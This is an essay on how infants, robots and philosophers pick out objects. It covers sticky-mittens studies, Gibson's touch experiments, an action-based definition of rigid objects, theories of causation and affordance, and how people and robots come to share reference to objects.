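### Whether handling things sharpens perception

Acting might speed up learning even if it is not required. *Improvements in Object Exploration Skills May Facilitate the Development of Object Segregation in Early Infancy* (Needham, 2000) compared infants between three and four months old who differed in how actively they explored objects. The more active explorers were more likely to see two touching things as separate. But infants who explore more may be ahead in other skills for unrelated reasons, so the comparison can't show that exploring caused the difference.

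To test for a causal effect, researchers have to give some infants extra experience. Needham's group did this in 2002 with "sticky mittens", which had Velcro on the palms that stuck to Velcro on the toys, so an infant who could not yet grasp could pick up a toy by swatting it. Three-month-olds played this way for about ten minutes a day for two weeks. Afterwards they made an average of seven reaches in four minutes, compared with five for infants who had no training.

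Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, reviewed the 17 studies that followed. In one by Libertus and Needham, the share of time that infants spent reaching and grasping rose from 12% to 30% after training with the mittens, and from 5% to 12% for infants whose parents moved the toys for them. The two groups improved by about the same proportion, and the mittens group started out reaching more than twice as much, so its larger gain in percentage points may not show an advantage for acting over watching. Another study found no immediate benefit but a gain in grasping at five months, and in a third, infants reached more after training with mittens that didn't stick.

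*Scaffolded reaching can encourage motor development* (Libertus, 2020) argued in reply that the overall pattern still suggests a benefit. *Learning from sticky mittens* (Needham, 2021) offered data from a new study that might help reconcile the results.

Libertus also co-authored the most careful test so far, *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study* (van den Berg et al., 2022). The team published its plan in advance and randomly assigned 96 three-month-olds in Sweden to three groups of 32. One group trained with the mittens, one watched a parent move the toys, and one had no training.

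| Group | Reaches before | Reaches after |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky mittens | 83 | 124 |
| Watching a parent | 74 | 114 |
| No training | 84 | 133 |

Infants in every group reached more as they grew older, and the mittens made no detectable difference. Families in the mittens group trained for about 90 minutes in total, less than the 140 minutes that ten minutes a day would have given, so a longer programme might have had some effect.

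Even a clear gain in reaching would not show that infants had become better at finding where one object ends and the next begins. These studies mostly measured reaching, attention and the understanding of other people's actions. Of these effects, van den Berg and Gredebäck consider the one on understanding other people well supported. In the first such study, three-month-olds who had used the mittens for 200 seconds looked longer when a person reached for a different toy than when the person reached for the same toy in a new place. Infants without this experience showed no such difference. If acting makes infants more attentive to what someone else is reaching for, it could help them learn about objects indirectly, by making them better at interpreting other people's pushes, but none of these studies tested this.

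### Active and passive touch

Bohg and colleagues give doubtful figures for James Gibson's experiment, from 49% correct with a still image to 99% by hand. They repeat these figures on their project's web page, and their picture of the irregular lumps comes from Gibson's *The Senses Considered as Perceptual Systems* (1966). But Gibson's account of the experiment with those lumps includes no such percentages and no comparison with still or rotating views.

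Gibson had a sculptor make ten objects, each with six bumps on the front and a smooth, rounded back. People felt an object behind a curtain, then judged whether a second one had the same shape. Beginners often made mistakes, but after an hour or more of practice an adult could complete a series of judgements without error. Gibson and a student, James Caviness, ran a related test in 1962, in which ten people felt each object and picked out its match by sight. They were right 89% of the time.

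The survey's figures may come from another experiment, which Gibson published in 1962. People felt one of six cookie cutters without seeing it and matched it to a drawing. They were right 95% of the time when they explored the edges with their fingers, and 49% when the experimenter pressed the cutter into their open palm. If the survey's 49% comes from this experiment, it describes passive touch, not vision, and Gibson's work would not support the large jump from looking to handling that the survey reports.

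Gibson's cookie-cutter experiment shows that people identify a shape better by exploring it with their fingers than by having it pressed into the palm. But only the exploring hand moved, so the difference may be due to motion rather than to who controlled it. Gibson also observed that when an experimenter stroked a blindfolded person's forearm with a rounded wedge, a sharp wedge, a small roller or a tuft of hair, the person could tell them apart without error. This supports the motion explanation, because the person was passive while the objects moved over the skin. Gibson was fairly confident of this result and asked others to repeat it.

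A fairer comparison keeps the motion the same whether or not the learner produces it. In *Modality specific and amodal aspects of object perception* (Streri, Spelke and Rameix, 1993), 4.5-month-old infants held two handles they could not see. When the infants moved the handles themselves, they perceived one object if the handles moved rigidly together and two if the handles could move relative to each other. When the handles moved the same way but the infants only held on, the results were unclear. This is the best evidence here that a learner's own action matters for finding objects, but it concerns touch, and infants who watched the rod could group its ends without moving anything.

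Bohg and colleagues also cite an experiment by Held and Hein in which pairs of kittens shared a carousel. In each pair, one kitten walked and its movements carried the other in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to guide their movements by sight. This is strong evidence that self-produced movement matters for coordinating eyes and limbs. It doesn't show that the passive kittens failed to see objects, since they may have seen them but been unable to act on what they saw.

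In an unpublished note, *On Exploratory vs. Performatory Manipulation*, Gibson (1963) objected that Held's experiments distinguish active from passive movement but do not distinguish movement made to find something out from movement made to achieve something. Someone carrying a cup to the sink, for example, is moving actively but is not testing whether the cup is stuck to its saucer.

### What the learner's own actions add

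If a watcher sees the same pushes and outcomes as the agent, and knows where and how hard the agent pushed, Bayes' rule gives both the same conclusion. Acting helps by producing data that watching would not provide, or not for a long time. Suppose people remove a jar's lid one in every twenty times they handle the jar. A watcher will wait twenty handlings on average to see the lid come off. A robot that can unscrew the lid can test whether it comes off on the first attempt.

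Acting also lets the learner control the timing. It can tug at a suitcase at random moments, much as Cog timed the reversals of its arm, whereas a watcher can't control when the belt stops and starts. The learner can repeat a push to check whether an odd result was a tracking error, or push from another side if the first push was inconclusive. It also normally knows what it is touching, even when its own arm blocks the view.

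An action isn't a good test of whether objects are separate just because the learner performs it. An infant who shakes a cot moves all the toys in it at once, and a robot that shakes a tray does the same to the cups on it. Each has exact information about its own action and can repeat it freely. But because the objects move together, more shaking of the same kind may only strengthen the impression that they are joined. A learner that watches someone else lift a single cup off the tray learns more, because that cup moves without the others.

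## Whether objects depend on what the agent can do

A robot that can only shake its tray may never find out that two cups are on it. One could say that the robot has missed a fact about the tray, or that the tray and cups are a single object for this robot, just as the glued cube and the table are for a child. The second description follows easily from the test that robots use to find rigid bodies, although it sounds odd.

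### From an action set to a partition

Divide a scene into small patches of surface, each with a position and an orientation. As before, $T_i(t)$ is the pose of patch $i$ at time $t$. Write $R_{ij}(t) = T_i(t)^{-1}\,T_j(t)$ for the pose of patch $j$ as seen from patch $i$. An agent has an action set $\mathcal{A}$, which includes sequences of actions and anything it can do with two hands at once. Two patches belong together for this agent, written $i \sim_{\mathcal{A}} j$, if

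$$R_{ij}(t) = R_{ij}(0) \quad \text{for every action in } \mathcal{A} \text{ and at every moment } t.$$

By this test, two parts belong to the same object if no available action changes their relative pose. Roboticists apply the test to the pushes a robot has made. Applying it to every push the robot could make turns a method for finding objects into a definition of them. This definition is extrapolated from the methods and not taken from any one paper.

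The relation has three properties:

- Every patch belongs with itself, because its pose relative to itself never changes.
- If $i$ belongs with $j$, then $j$ belongs with $i$, because $R_{ji} = R_{ij}^{-1}$, and the inverse of a constant is constant.
- If $i$ belongs with $j$ and $j$ with $k$, then $i$ belongs with $k$, because $R_{ik} = R_{ij}R_{jk}$, and the product of two constants is constant.

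Any relation with these properties gives a partition.

Suppose the agent gains new actions while keeping its old ones, so its action set grows from $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{A}'$. If no action in $\mathcal{A}'$ changes the relative pose of two patches, then no action in $\mathcal{A}$ does either, because $\mathcal{A}'$ includes every action in $\mathcal{A}$. Every unit under $\mathcal{A}'$ therefore lies inside a single unit under $\mathcal{A}$, so new actions can split units but never join them.

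This holds only if the agent keeps its old actions. A robot that swaps its gripper for a suction cup may no longer be able to pull two things apart, and they then become one unit again. An agent that can do nothing to a motionless scene has a single unit, the whole scene, while an agent with no limits could separate every patch from its neighbours.

### Six blocks on a table

Suppose six blocks lie on a table. Block E weighs 10 kilograms, and A, B, C, D and F weigh 0.1 kilograms each. A magnet holds A and B together against a pull of up to 3 newtons, a screw joins C and D, and E and F are loose. The coefficient of friction is 0.5, so sliding a block takes a force of half its weight, $0.5 \times m \times 9.8$. That is about 0.5 newtons for a small block and 49 newtons for E. The robot pulls blocks slowly in straight lines along the table.

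An arm that can exert 2 newtons can slide A and B as a pair, which takes 1 newton. It can also slide C and D as a pair, and F by itself. It cannot move E, so E's patches keep their pose relative to the tabletop whatever the arm does. E therefore counts as part of the table, much as Cog treated anything too heavy for it to move as an obstacle.

A 60-newton arm can slide E, but it still can't separate A from B, even though it is twenty times as strong as the magnet. When the arm slowly pulls A, B slides along with it, and the friction on B puts only 0.5 newtons on the joint. A and B will separate only if something holds B back. A second arm can do this with 2.5 newtons, since friction supplies the other 0.5, while the first arm pulls A with slightly more than 3.5. Two 2-newton arms would be too weak.

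| What the robot has | Units it can move separately |
|---|---|
| One 2 N arm | AB, CD, F |
| One 60 N arm | AB, CD, E, F |
| Two 60 N arms | A, B, CD, E, F |
| Two 60 N arms and a screwdriver | A, B, C, D, E, F and the screw |

Each row's partition is finer than the one above it, as the proof requires. The blocks on a rail followed the same pattern, with a selectivity score that gave one unit when they were glued and two when they were free.

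Strength is only one part of an action set. If the arm can jerk the blocks, the magnet also has to accelerate B. Because the two blocks have the same mass and friction, the magnet transmits half of any pull on A, and a sudden pull of more than 6 newtons breaks the joint. The 60-newton arm could then separate A from B by itself. If B is wider than A, the arm could also hook B's protruding edge behind E and pull slowly. E would hold B back as a second arm would, so what the robot can separate also depends on what else is on the table.

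### Thresholds, hinges and towels

No camera measures a pose exactly, so a real program has to allow some tolerance, which breaks the third step of the proof. Suppose the tolerance is 1 millimetre, and bending a flexible ruler shifts each of three patches along it by 0.7 millimetres relative to the next. Neighbouring patches pass the test, but the two outer ones, which shift by 1.4 millimetres relative to each other, fail it. The middle patch then belongs with both of its neighbours, but they do not belong with each other, so the test does not partition the patches. A program can restore a partition by grouping all patches connected by a chain of pairs that pass, but a long enough chain can join patches that move very differently.

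Learning systems usually also relax "no action separates the parts" to "few actions separate the parts", because their data is noisy. New actions can then make two objects count as one. Suppose a program counts a cup and saucer as one object if they stay together in at least 70% of the robot's actions. They stay together in six of ten, so they count as two. The robot then learns ten new ways to shake the tray, all of which keep them together. They now stay together in 16 of 20 actions, or 80%, so they count as one object, although the robot can still separate them as before.

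Hinges and cloth cause a different difficulty. Katz and Brock's distance test groups the pivot of a pair of scissors with both blades, so the groups overlap and don't form a partition. Comparing full poses solves this, because the rivet can turn with only one blade or with neither. But this method never groups the scissors as one object, and it still splits a towel into pieces.

A looser definition would group two patches if there is a limit to how far apart the agent can move them. This also gives a partition, because the distance from $i$ to $k$ is never more than the distance from $i$ to $j$ plus the distance from $j$ to $k$. The scissors and the towel would each be one object. But a dog and the lamp post it is tied to would also be one object if the agent can't undo the lead. In a locked room, the walls limit every distance, so everything in the room would be one object.

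The result therefore holds for rigid things, exact measurements and a fixed list of actions. Even under those conditions, it leaves open whether the partition describes the table or only the robot's interactions with it.

### Affordances and a naive agent

James Gibson, who ran the touch experiments, also developed an influential account of how surroundings matter to an animal because of what it can do. He called what the environment offers an animal an "affordance", a word he coined in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*. A rigid, level surface at knee height affords sitting, so a bench may be a seat for an adult but not for a child, whose knees are lower. A person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch one. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, affordances are the main things animals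 perceive in Gibson's theory. An ant, for instance, perceives something to eat where a person might describe a glob of honey.

Someone who thinks that objects are relative to ability can apply this to their boundaries as well as their uses. Without an agent in mind, there is no obvious reason to count the blocks on a table rather than the splinters or grains of wood. The set of actions an agent can perform supplies a reason, and it also explains why different divisions suit different agents, since a boundary that an agent can't use makes no difference to its plans.

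Gibson did not take this step. *The Meaningful Environment*, in the same book, defines a detached object as one that is completely surrounded by air or water and can move without any surface breaking. An attached object is continuous with something else, often the ground. This definition doesn't mention how strong anyone is. Applied to the table, it plausibly gives six blocks and a screw, whichever arm the robot has, because pulling off a magnet or removing a screw breaks no surface. It also doesn't count the splinters in a block as separate objects, because separating a splinter does break a surface.

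An object's affordances can vary while the object stays the same. Gibson notes that one stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or a pendulum bob. He says that affordances are neither objective nor subjective, or are both, but he insists that the environment "does not depend on the organism for its existence". He also allows for affordances that no animal has used yet.

Gibson's account still depends somewhat on point of view. He counts a tree as an attached object for animals, because it is rooted in the ground like a house with foundations, but as a detached object when considered as a plant, with roots that run between particles of soil. He also thinks that a tool becomes almost part of the body while someone is using it. A person who picks up a screwdriver can now separate C from D, but the screwdriver no longer counts as an object in the person's surroundings.

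A robot might arrive at objects with even less to start from. Laflaquière and Hemion (2016), in *Grounding object perception in a naive agent's sensorimotor experience*, describe an agent that at first knows nothing about its body or the world. It records only that a sensory state $s_i$, followed by a movement $\Delta m_{ij}$, leads to another sensory state $s_j$. An object is a set of such states and movements for which

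$$P(s_i, \Delta m_{ij}, s_j) \geq \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a high probability. Their analogy is a bottle. A person who sees the cap can predict that looking in a certain direction will bring the label into view, wherever the bottle is standing.

The idea was tested in a simulated world, a single row of 150 cells, each with a value from 1 to 10. An object was a block of 40 cells with fixed values, and the agent's sensor covered three cells at a time. In the first scene, every movement had a predictable result, so the whole scene counted as one object. The simulation then moved the object 350 times. Of the 27 distinctive readings in the first scene, seven stayed linked to one another throughout, and these became the agent's representation of the object.

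The background also became an object, because it never changed. In another run, the background had a 5% chance of changing between scenes, and its links became weak. At that rate, the original background would last 20 scenes on average, so its links would hold in only about 6% of the 350 scenes.

This agent moved only its sensor, and the simulation moved the object. What the agent found therefore depended on what happened in its world and what it could sense, not on what it could push. Laflaquière and Hemion say that an agent with different sensors and motors would build a different network of states, equally relevant to that agent. But different encodings need not mean different objects. For example, a touch sensor and a light sensor that both respond to the same 40 cells would encode the same object in two ways.

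Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Perception*, give the agent's movements a larger role. They hold that how an agent's movements change its sensory input defines a "perceptive ontology", the categories into which it can sort its experience. For example, a sensor's reading stays the same when it slides along a line or turns around the centre of a circle. An agent that could not make the turning movement could not recognise a circle this way. An agent also cannot discover a regularity that its behaviour never exposes it to.

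In one simulation, an agent measures its distance to a wall as it turns. If the wall never moves, the agent can predict every reading from its own position and has no reason to think anything exists outside itself. But the wall does exist in the simulation, so this conclusion is only about what the agent has reason to believe. Inferring what exists for an agent from what it can learn requires a further premise, which the simulations do not supply.

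### The Sun, a mountain and a passing bus

The Sun should be a problem for any account that ties objects to what an agent can do, because no agent can move it. The definition of $\sim_{\mathcal{A}}$ separates the Sun from the ground, but only because the Sun crosses the sky whatever action the agent takes.

To count only the agent's own effects, one can compare each action with doing nothing, as Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues do for controllable factors. Two patches then belong together if their relative pose is always what it would have been anyway:

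$$R_{ij}^{a}(t) = R_{ij}^{\text{nothing}}(t) \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ in } \mathcal{A} \text{ and every } t.$$

The proof still works. But if the agent can't affect the Sun, the ground or a passing bus, nothing it does changes how they move relative to one another, so all three count as one object. Yet a child who has seen a bus drive off while the street stayed where it was knows that the bus and the street are separate objects.

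An ability theory can avoid this result by letting observed motion count as well. The bus and the Sun then qualify as objects, but the agent's abilities no longer determine what the objects are, because an agent that could move nothing would still find both.

Mountains do not move noticeably in a human lifetime, so either version of the definition treats them as part of the ground. This has some support from Gibson, who says that an attached object may be "merely a convexity", a fair description of a mountain. He also distinguishes objects, which people can count, from the ground, which they can't. People can count two peaks on the horizon, but both versions treat the peaks and the valley between them as a single unit.

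SpelkeBench, the test set of movable objects, leaves out sinks and traffic signs because people don't normally move them. This is sensible for testing predictions of motion, but it isn't a good reason to claim that a kitchen sink is not an object.

### Interventions that nobody can carry out

Philosophers have had a similar argument about causes. In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. On this agency theory, people understand causation because they have experienced achieving one thing by doing another.

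Earthquakes are a difficulty for a theory that explains causation by what people can manipulate. Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, but nobody can manipulate the plates. Menzies and Price replied that the plates resemble something people can manipulate, such as a seismologist's model, in their intrinsic, non-causal features. James Woodward, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, objects that small models often leave out processes that matter at full size. A model resembles the plates in the relevant way only if the same causes are at work in both, so the theory would have to use the idea of a cause to explain what a cause is.

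Woodward's own account does not require an agent, since wind or a falling rock can intervene as well as a hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this account to the Moon and the tides. Perhaps no physical process could shift the Moon without also disturbing the tides by some other route. Woodward argues that the Moon's gravity still causes the tides, because we can use Newtonian mechanics to work out what would happen if something changed that gravity alone. An intervention is possible in his sense if we can reliably work out its effects from well-founded theory.

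This suggests defining objects without reference to anyone's strength. Two things are separate if some possible intervention would move one and leave the other where it is, whether or not anyone can carry it out. E is then separate from the table even when the only arm in the room exerts 2 newtons, and the Sun is separate from the Earth. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, quotes Woodward's complaint that the alternative gives people "god-like powers", since it would be magical if a relationship came into existence because somebody became able to exploit it. The same complaint applies to the blocks, as bringing a stronger arm into the laboratory does not seem to create an object on the table.

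Mountains remain difficult because we have to decide where to cut one from the ground before we can use physics to predict what would happen if something lifted it. The cut could follow the tree line or the valley floor, or go ten kilometres down. Each of these is a definite intervention, and adding more interventions doesn't help to choose among them.

If all possible interventions count, each corner of the cube is a separate object, and so is every grain and molecule. The finest partition is then the correct one, which leaves only particles and no ordinary objects. Schölkopf and colleagues avoid a similar result by making the level of detail depend on which interventions are available.

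An interventionist could try to stop the slide by distinguishing between moving a thing and breaking a bond. Pulling one corner of the cube moves the whole cube. Moving the corner alone requires sawing through the wood that joins it to the rest. If interventions may move anything with any force but must leave every bond intact, the six blocks form four units for every agent: AB, CD, E and F. A cube glued to the table is then part of the table until someone chisels it off, even for the carpenter who is able to do so.

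This rule works only with an account of what counts as a bond, which the idea of an intervention does not provide. Strength cannot be the criterion, because the magnet counts as a bond and friction as mere contact, even though the magnet gives way at 3 newtons and friction resists up to 49 before E slides. Resistance to being pulled away would distinguish the magnet from friction, which resists only sliding, but it would also make a suction cup's grip on a window a bond, and most people would call the cup a separate object.

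### What ability could still contribute

Price defends a revised form of the agency theory by comparing causes with colours. Sunsets were red before anything had eyes, because people apply their present standards to times when nobody was looking. Only the concept of red depends on people. He and Menzies used the same reasoning for causes. They thought agents with different powers would recognise the same range of causal relations, as long as they reasoned by analogy from what they could do to what they couldn't. The only exception would be a creature that could not act at all, such as an intelligent tree.

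If this is right, the agency theory of causation gives little support to the view that the glued cube is one object for a child and two for a carpenter. The child has pulled other things apart, so can understand that somebody with the right tool could detach the cube. A person needs to be able to separate some things to acquire the idea of separation, but can then apply the idea far beyond what they can separate themselves.

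Price has since argued that differences between agents can go deeper. His main example is an agent whose sense of time runs in the opposite direction to ours, and who would disagree with us about which events are causes and which are effects. He compares this with the word "foreigner". People on each side of a border apply it to those on the other, and neither side is mistaken. Foreigners are still real, and there are facts to discover about them. "Things we can move separately" might work the same way. Two robots with different arms would apply the phrase to different things, but everything on the table would be just as real.

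A more everyday variation comes from which possibilities people take seriously. Price borrows Woodward's example of a patient who dies for lack of antibiotics. A stranger in a distant city could have brought some, but nobody blames the stranger, because nobody regards this as a serious possibility. Speakers who disagree about which possibilities are serious will disagree about causes, and Woodward accepts that this introduces a small subjective element. Someone clearing a kitchen table doesn't treat sawing it up as a serious possibility, so its legs are not separate things to carry, but for someone moving house, taking off the legs is a serious possibility.

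This is a better way to choose a level of detail than ability alone. Most adults could snap a pencil in half, but few would therefore count it as two objects.

Woodward distinguishes three ways of understanding what an action does, in a passage Price also quotes. An agent may understand only that its own actions have certain effects. It may also understand that other agents' actions have the same effects, or that the same thing can happen with no agent involved. With a jar, for example, an agent might learn that it can twist the lid off, then that other people can too, and finally that a lid can work loose by itself in a van. An agent that has learned all three can understand what makes two things separate without referring to its own actions.

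### The strength of bonds

Another position is that the strength with which a magnet, a screw or glue holds the blocks together does not depend on the agent. Agents with different abilities only discover different parts of the same fact. A weak arm and a strong one may get different results when they pull on the same blocks, just as a bridge of fixed strength may hold a cyclist but not a lorry.

*Material Objects as Singular Subjects of Perception* comes close to this view. It describes material objects as causally coherent units that move, act and are acted upon as wholes, whereas people generally perceive a body of water as a collection of parts. The rest of the position is a reconstruction.

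The simplest model assigns each joint the force needed to break it. For any threshold force, parts connected by joints stronger than the threshold form a group. Raising the threshold can only split groups, so the partitions are ordered from coarse to fine. This sequence is the same for all agents, and an agent's strength determines which partition applies to it.

The six blocks show that this is too simple. The 60-newton arm can separate E from the table, which takes 49 newtons, but it can't separate A from B, which would take only 3 newtons if something held B. The screw would resist a very hard pull, yet a child with a screwdriver can remove it. Agents also don't fit into a single sequence. A robot with two arms and no screwdriver can separate A from B but not C from D, while a robot that has a screwdriver but can't hold B still may be able to separate only C from D. In that case, neither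 robot's partition is finer than the other's.

The position survives in a more complicated form. What is objective is the full list of which actions, under which conditions, would separate which parts. Give this list an action set, and it returns a partition:

$$\mathcal{A} \;\longmapsto\; \text{the partition under } \sim_{\mathcal{A}}.$$

Agents have different action sets, and the same rule turns each set into a partition. A weak robot can be wrong about what a stronger one would find, and an engineer can work out the answer without sharing either robot's abilities. This account keeps the ability view's correct claim that no single level suits every agent, and it explains why a new arm seems to reveal E instead of creating it.

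The Sun fits this position well. Gravity holds it together, and for a sphere of uniform density the energy needed to pull it completely apart is

$$\frac{3GM^2}{5R} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{41} \text{ joules},$$

which is about as much as the Sun gives off in 19 million years. Nothing ties it to the Earth with comparable strength. No agent comes into the calculation, which is an advantage over the account in *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing*. *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing* describes a material object as one "that can act on me as I can act on it". The Sun warms people, but they can do next to nothing to it in return.

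A mountain has no such boundary, because the rock is no weaker at the foot of the slope. Miners who remove a mountain take it away as rubble, and they could have made their cuts anywhere. The bond view therefore counts a mountain as part of the Earth's crust. One can accept this and say that "mountain" names a place, since places, as Gibson remarks, need not have sharp boundaries.

Particles are less of a problem here because the list includes every level at once. It shows that a chisel can separate the cube from the table and that a saw can separate the corner from the cube. For the same reason, it doesn't distinguish the cube as an object from the corner as a mere part. That requires a further principle, such as Gibson's rule about broken surfaces or a preference for places where bonds suddenly become much weaker. Bond strength drops sharply at the joint if the glue is weak, but not if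 the glue is stronger than the wood, in which case the carpenter may well tear the tabletop when removing the cube.

*Un-debunking ordinary objects with the help of predictive processing* argues that a scientific account of where perceptions of ordinary objects come from could support realism about those objects, depending on the details. This would counter the suspicion that objects are only a by-product of how perception works, and that people believe in cups because grouping patches that way is useful for a brain. The blocks suggest how this could work. If a robot groups A with B because a magnet joins them, the magnet is part of the explanation of its belief, and having a cause does not undermine the belief.

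### Objects for a perceiver

In the philosopher E. J. Green's 2019 theory, objects depend on what a system can perceive, not on what it can move. For something to be an object for a perceptual system, its parts must form regularities that the system can perceive and that are sustained by causes in the world. Adding anything else to it must also significantly reduce that regularity.

The causal condition rules out accidental patterns. Geese that fly in a V affect one another's flight, so the flock can count as an object. Birds that cross the sky in the same formation by chance don't count as one, even if they look the same. The regularity condition keeps objects from being too large. A tree can't be part of the flock, for example, because it doesn't fit the flock's pattern. The condition about adding things keeps objects from being too small. A patch in the middle of a plain black square isn't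 an object, because one can extend it to the edges of the square without losing regularity.

This theory handles the particle problem without restricting interventions. The corner of a plain cube is too small to be an object because the rest of the cube continues its colour and texture, even if a saw could easily remove the corner. The theory also covers things nobody moves. The Sun is a bright disc whose parts gravity holds in the same arrangement. A mountain stands out against the sky, and extending it to include the air or the plain would lose the regularity of its slopes. Its lower edge may be vague, but this theory, unlike the others, can explain why people see two peaks instead of one piece of crust.

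The agent's ability matters only through its senses. A system that detects temperature differences might find a boundary in a wall that looks uniform, because a hot pipe runs behind part of it. Attention may matter too. A person can concentrate on two neighbouring tiles in a bathroom wall and see them as a pair, although the pattern continues on every side. Green's condition would exclude this pair for being too small, so he must either treat it as less than an object or let the viewer's interest help determine what an object is.

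Green's theory is least useful for the problem that Cog's designers started with. Under this theory, a red cube on a yellow table counts as an object because of its colour and shape, even if somebody glues it down, and most people would describe the scene the same way. But a robot that plans to pick up the cube also needs to know about the glue, which doesn't change any regularity the robot can see.

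## How people and AI systems can refer to the same objects

Suppose a person asks a kitchen robot to put away the lid of a jar. The robot has only moved the jar with its lid on, so it has learned to treat the two as one unit. It might put the whole jar in the drawer for lids, or reply that it can't find a lid. The person and the robot are looking at the same counter, but the person divides what's on it into smaller objects.

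### Joining units and splitting them

When one partition is finer than another, each unit of the coarser one is a union of units of the finer one. The person can therefore refer to anything the robot has a unit for. The robot's jar, for example, is the glass and the lid together. But the robot can't refer to the lid alone, because any combination of its units that includes the lid also includes the glass.

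The six blocks on the table show how much this can leave out. A robot with one 60-newton arm has four units (AB, CD, E and F), so it can pick out $2^4 - 1 = 15$ different collections of things. A robot with two such arms and a screwdriver has seven units and can pick out $2^7 - 1 = 127$. These include a counterpart for each of the first robot's 15 collections, plus 112 collections for which the first robot has no counterpart.

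The kitchen robot may still detect the jar's lid, a red disc, and could outline it and touch it on request. But it doesn't predict that the lid can move separately from the glass, and it needs that prediction to follow a request to put the lid away.

If a person treats a jar and its lid as two objects and a robot treats them as one, most requests won't reveal the difference. "Pass me the jar" and "wipe the jar" have the same result either way. If one request in twenty concerns the lid alone, the chance that ten requests in a row go smoothly is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Ten successes would give the person some reason to believe that the robot understands jars, even though the mismatch remains.

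Sometimes neither partition is finer. Suppose two clips join three blocks, A, B and C, in a row. One robot can open only the left clip, so its units are A and BC. Another can open only the right clip, so its units are AB and C. The only thing for which both have a counterpart is the whole row. But a robot can learn a boundary by watching as well as by acting. If each robot watches the other open its clip, both can form the common refinement of their partitions $P$ and $Q$, which consists of every overlap between a unit of one and a unit of the other:

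$$\{\,p \cap q \;:\; p \in P,\; q \in Q,\; p \cap q \neq \varnothing\,\}.$$

Here that gives A, B and C. Neither robot can detach anything it couldn't detach before. The second still can't detach A, but it can now understand a request for A and pass the job to the first. Communication between the robots therefore depends on which things they know to be separable, and these can include many more things than either robot can separate itself.

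Two robots that work together may discover more than the common refinement. For instance, if a magnet joins the two blocks, one robot could hold one block while the other robot pulls the second block away, although neither robot could separate them by pulling slowly alone.

### Pointing at a rabbit

Even if a person and an AI system divide a scene into the same units, they still have to learn which word refers to which unit. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine imagined a linguist studying a language unrelated to any the linguist knows. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit parts", and pointing doesn't distinguish the two because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

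The linguist cannot rule out rabbit parts by pointing at the ear, then at the foot, and asking whether this is the same gavagai. The linguist has to ask in the local language, and the expression translated as "the same as" might mean "part of the same animal as", so the answer would be "yes" on either translation. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) summarises Quine's claim that one can take "rabbit" to apply to rabbits, to temporal slices of rabbits or to their undetached parts, with no significant effect on which sentences count as true. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which of these the word refers to.

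When a person and an AI system handle the same objects together, they rule out most of the things a new word could refer to. Suppose a camera divides its image of a closed jar into 20 patches, and a person points at one patch on the lid and says a new word. If the word could refer to any set of patches that includes that one, there are $2^{19}$, or 524,288, possibilities. If it has to refer to something that both have learned can be moved separately, only two remain, the lid alone and the lid with the glass. If the person means the lid alone, they can show this by lifting it off, carrying it away from the glass and repeating the word.

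In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, the AI alignment researchers Wentworth and Lorell (2024) point out that a child can learn a word from a handful of examples, sometimes from one. If a child's visual input were a million bits and any yes-or-no function of it could be a word's meaning, identifying the right one would take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ bits of information. They infer that the set of possible meanings is small. A commenter replied that the set could be immense as long as speaker and learner find the same few meanings likely, and Wentworth mostly accepted this. A parent and child will tend to find the same meanings likely because they have similar bodies and handle the same things, but a robot with a different body may find different meanings likely.

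Moving a lid to show a robot what "lid" means does not resolve Quine's puzzle, because every undetached part of the lid moves too. The robot could still take "lid" to mean "lid part", but requests that involve counting can reveal the difference. If it understands "two" in the usual way, it might respond to a request for two lids by bringing one, which has at least two parts. To avoid all such errors while keeping its interpretation of "lid", it would have to reinterpret "two" and "same" as well, and then it would always bring what the person wanted. Whatever Quine's argument shows about meaning, the remaining uncertainty would not affect which objects the robot brings.

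Lifting the lid still doesn't show whether the word names this particular lid or applies to lids in general, or whether it would also apply to a saucer laid over the jar. The robot needs more examples to resolve these uncertainties, because pushing the lid around won't help.

### Robots that invent words

*A Bird's-Eye View of Naming Game Dynamics* (2020) describes the Talking Heads experiment, which the AI researcher Luc Steels ran in the late 1990s. Software agents looked through digital cameras at objects in a shared scene and invented words for them. The agents interacted according to fixed rules, and a common dictionary eventually emerged without direct outside control.

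To refer to the same things, agents have to coordinate their categories as well as their words. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) describes a guessing game that Steels and Belpaeme published in 2005, in which a sender and a receiver communicate about one colour shown among others. Each agent has a module that sorts colours into categories and another that links categories to words. Two agents could both say "wabo" and still fail, because one applies it to orange and the other to orange and red.

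In *Perspective alignment in spatial language*, Steels and Loetzsch used physical robots that wandered around indoors, tracking each other and some orange balls, which they saw from different positions. The robots started with no words or categories. After a successful exchange, a robot raised its scores for the word it had used and the category the word expressed. Over many exchanges, the robots came to use the same words and categories.

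These experiments are good evidence that machines with different viewpoints can build up a shared vocabulary from use alone. They are less relevant to the jar, because the robots found the balls with standard image processing that the researchers supplied and never had to agree on where a ball ended. Even if the robots did have to agree on this, pointing would be a weak test of whether they had succeeded. A robot that treats the jar as one unit might respond to "lid" by touching the jar near the top. The speaker would count this as correct, and both would strengthen a pairing of word and object that would fail when someone wanted the lid moved.

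### Talking with a robot that sees the table differently

In *Towards Mediating Shared Perceptual Basis in Situated Dialogue*, Liu, Fang and Chai (2012) of Michigan State University studied people and machines that look at the same table but recognise different things on it. They simulated this mismatch with two people. The "director" saw a picture of everyday items such as fruit and office supplies, some of which had secret names. The "matcher" saw only drawings of what a vision program had recognised in the picture. If the program mistook an apple for a pear, the matcher saw a drawing of a pear. The director had to tell the matcher which item had which name.

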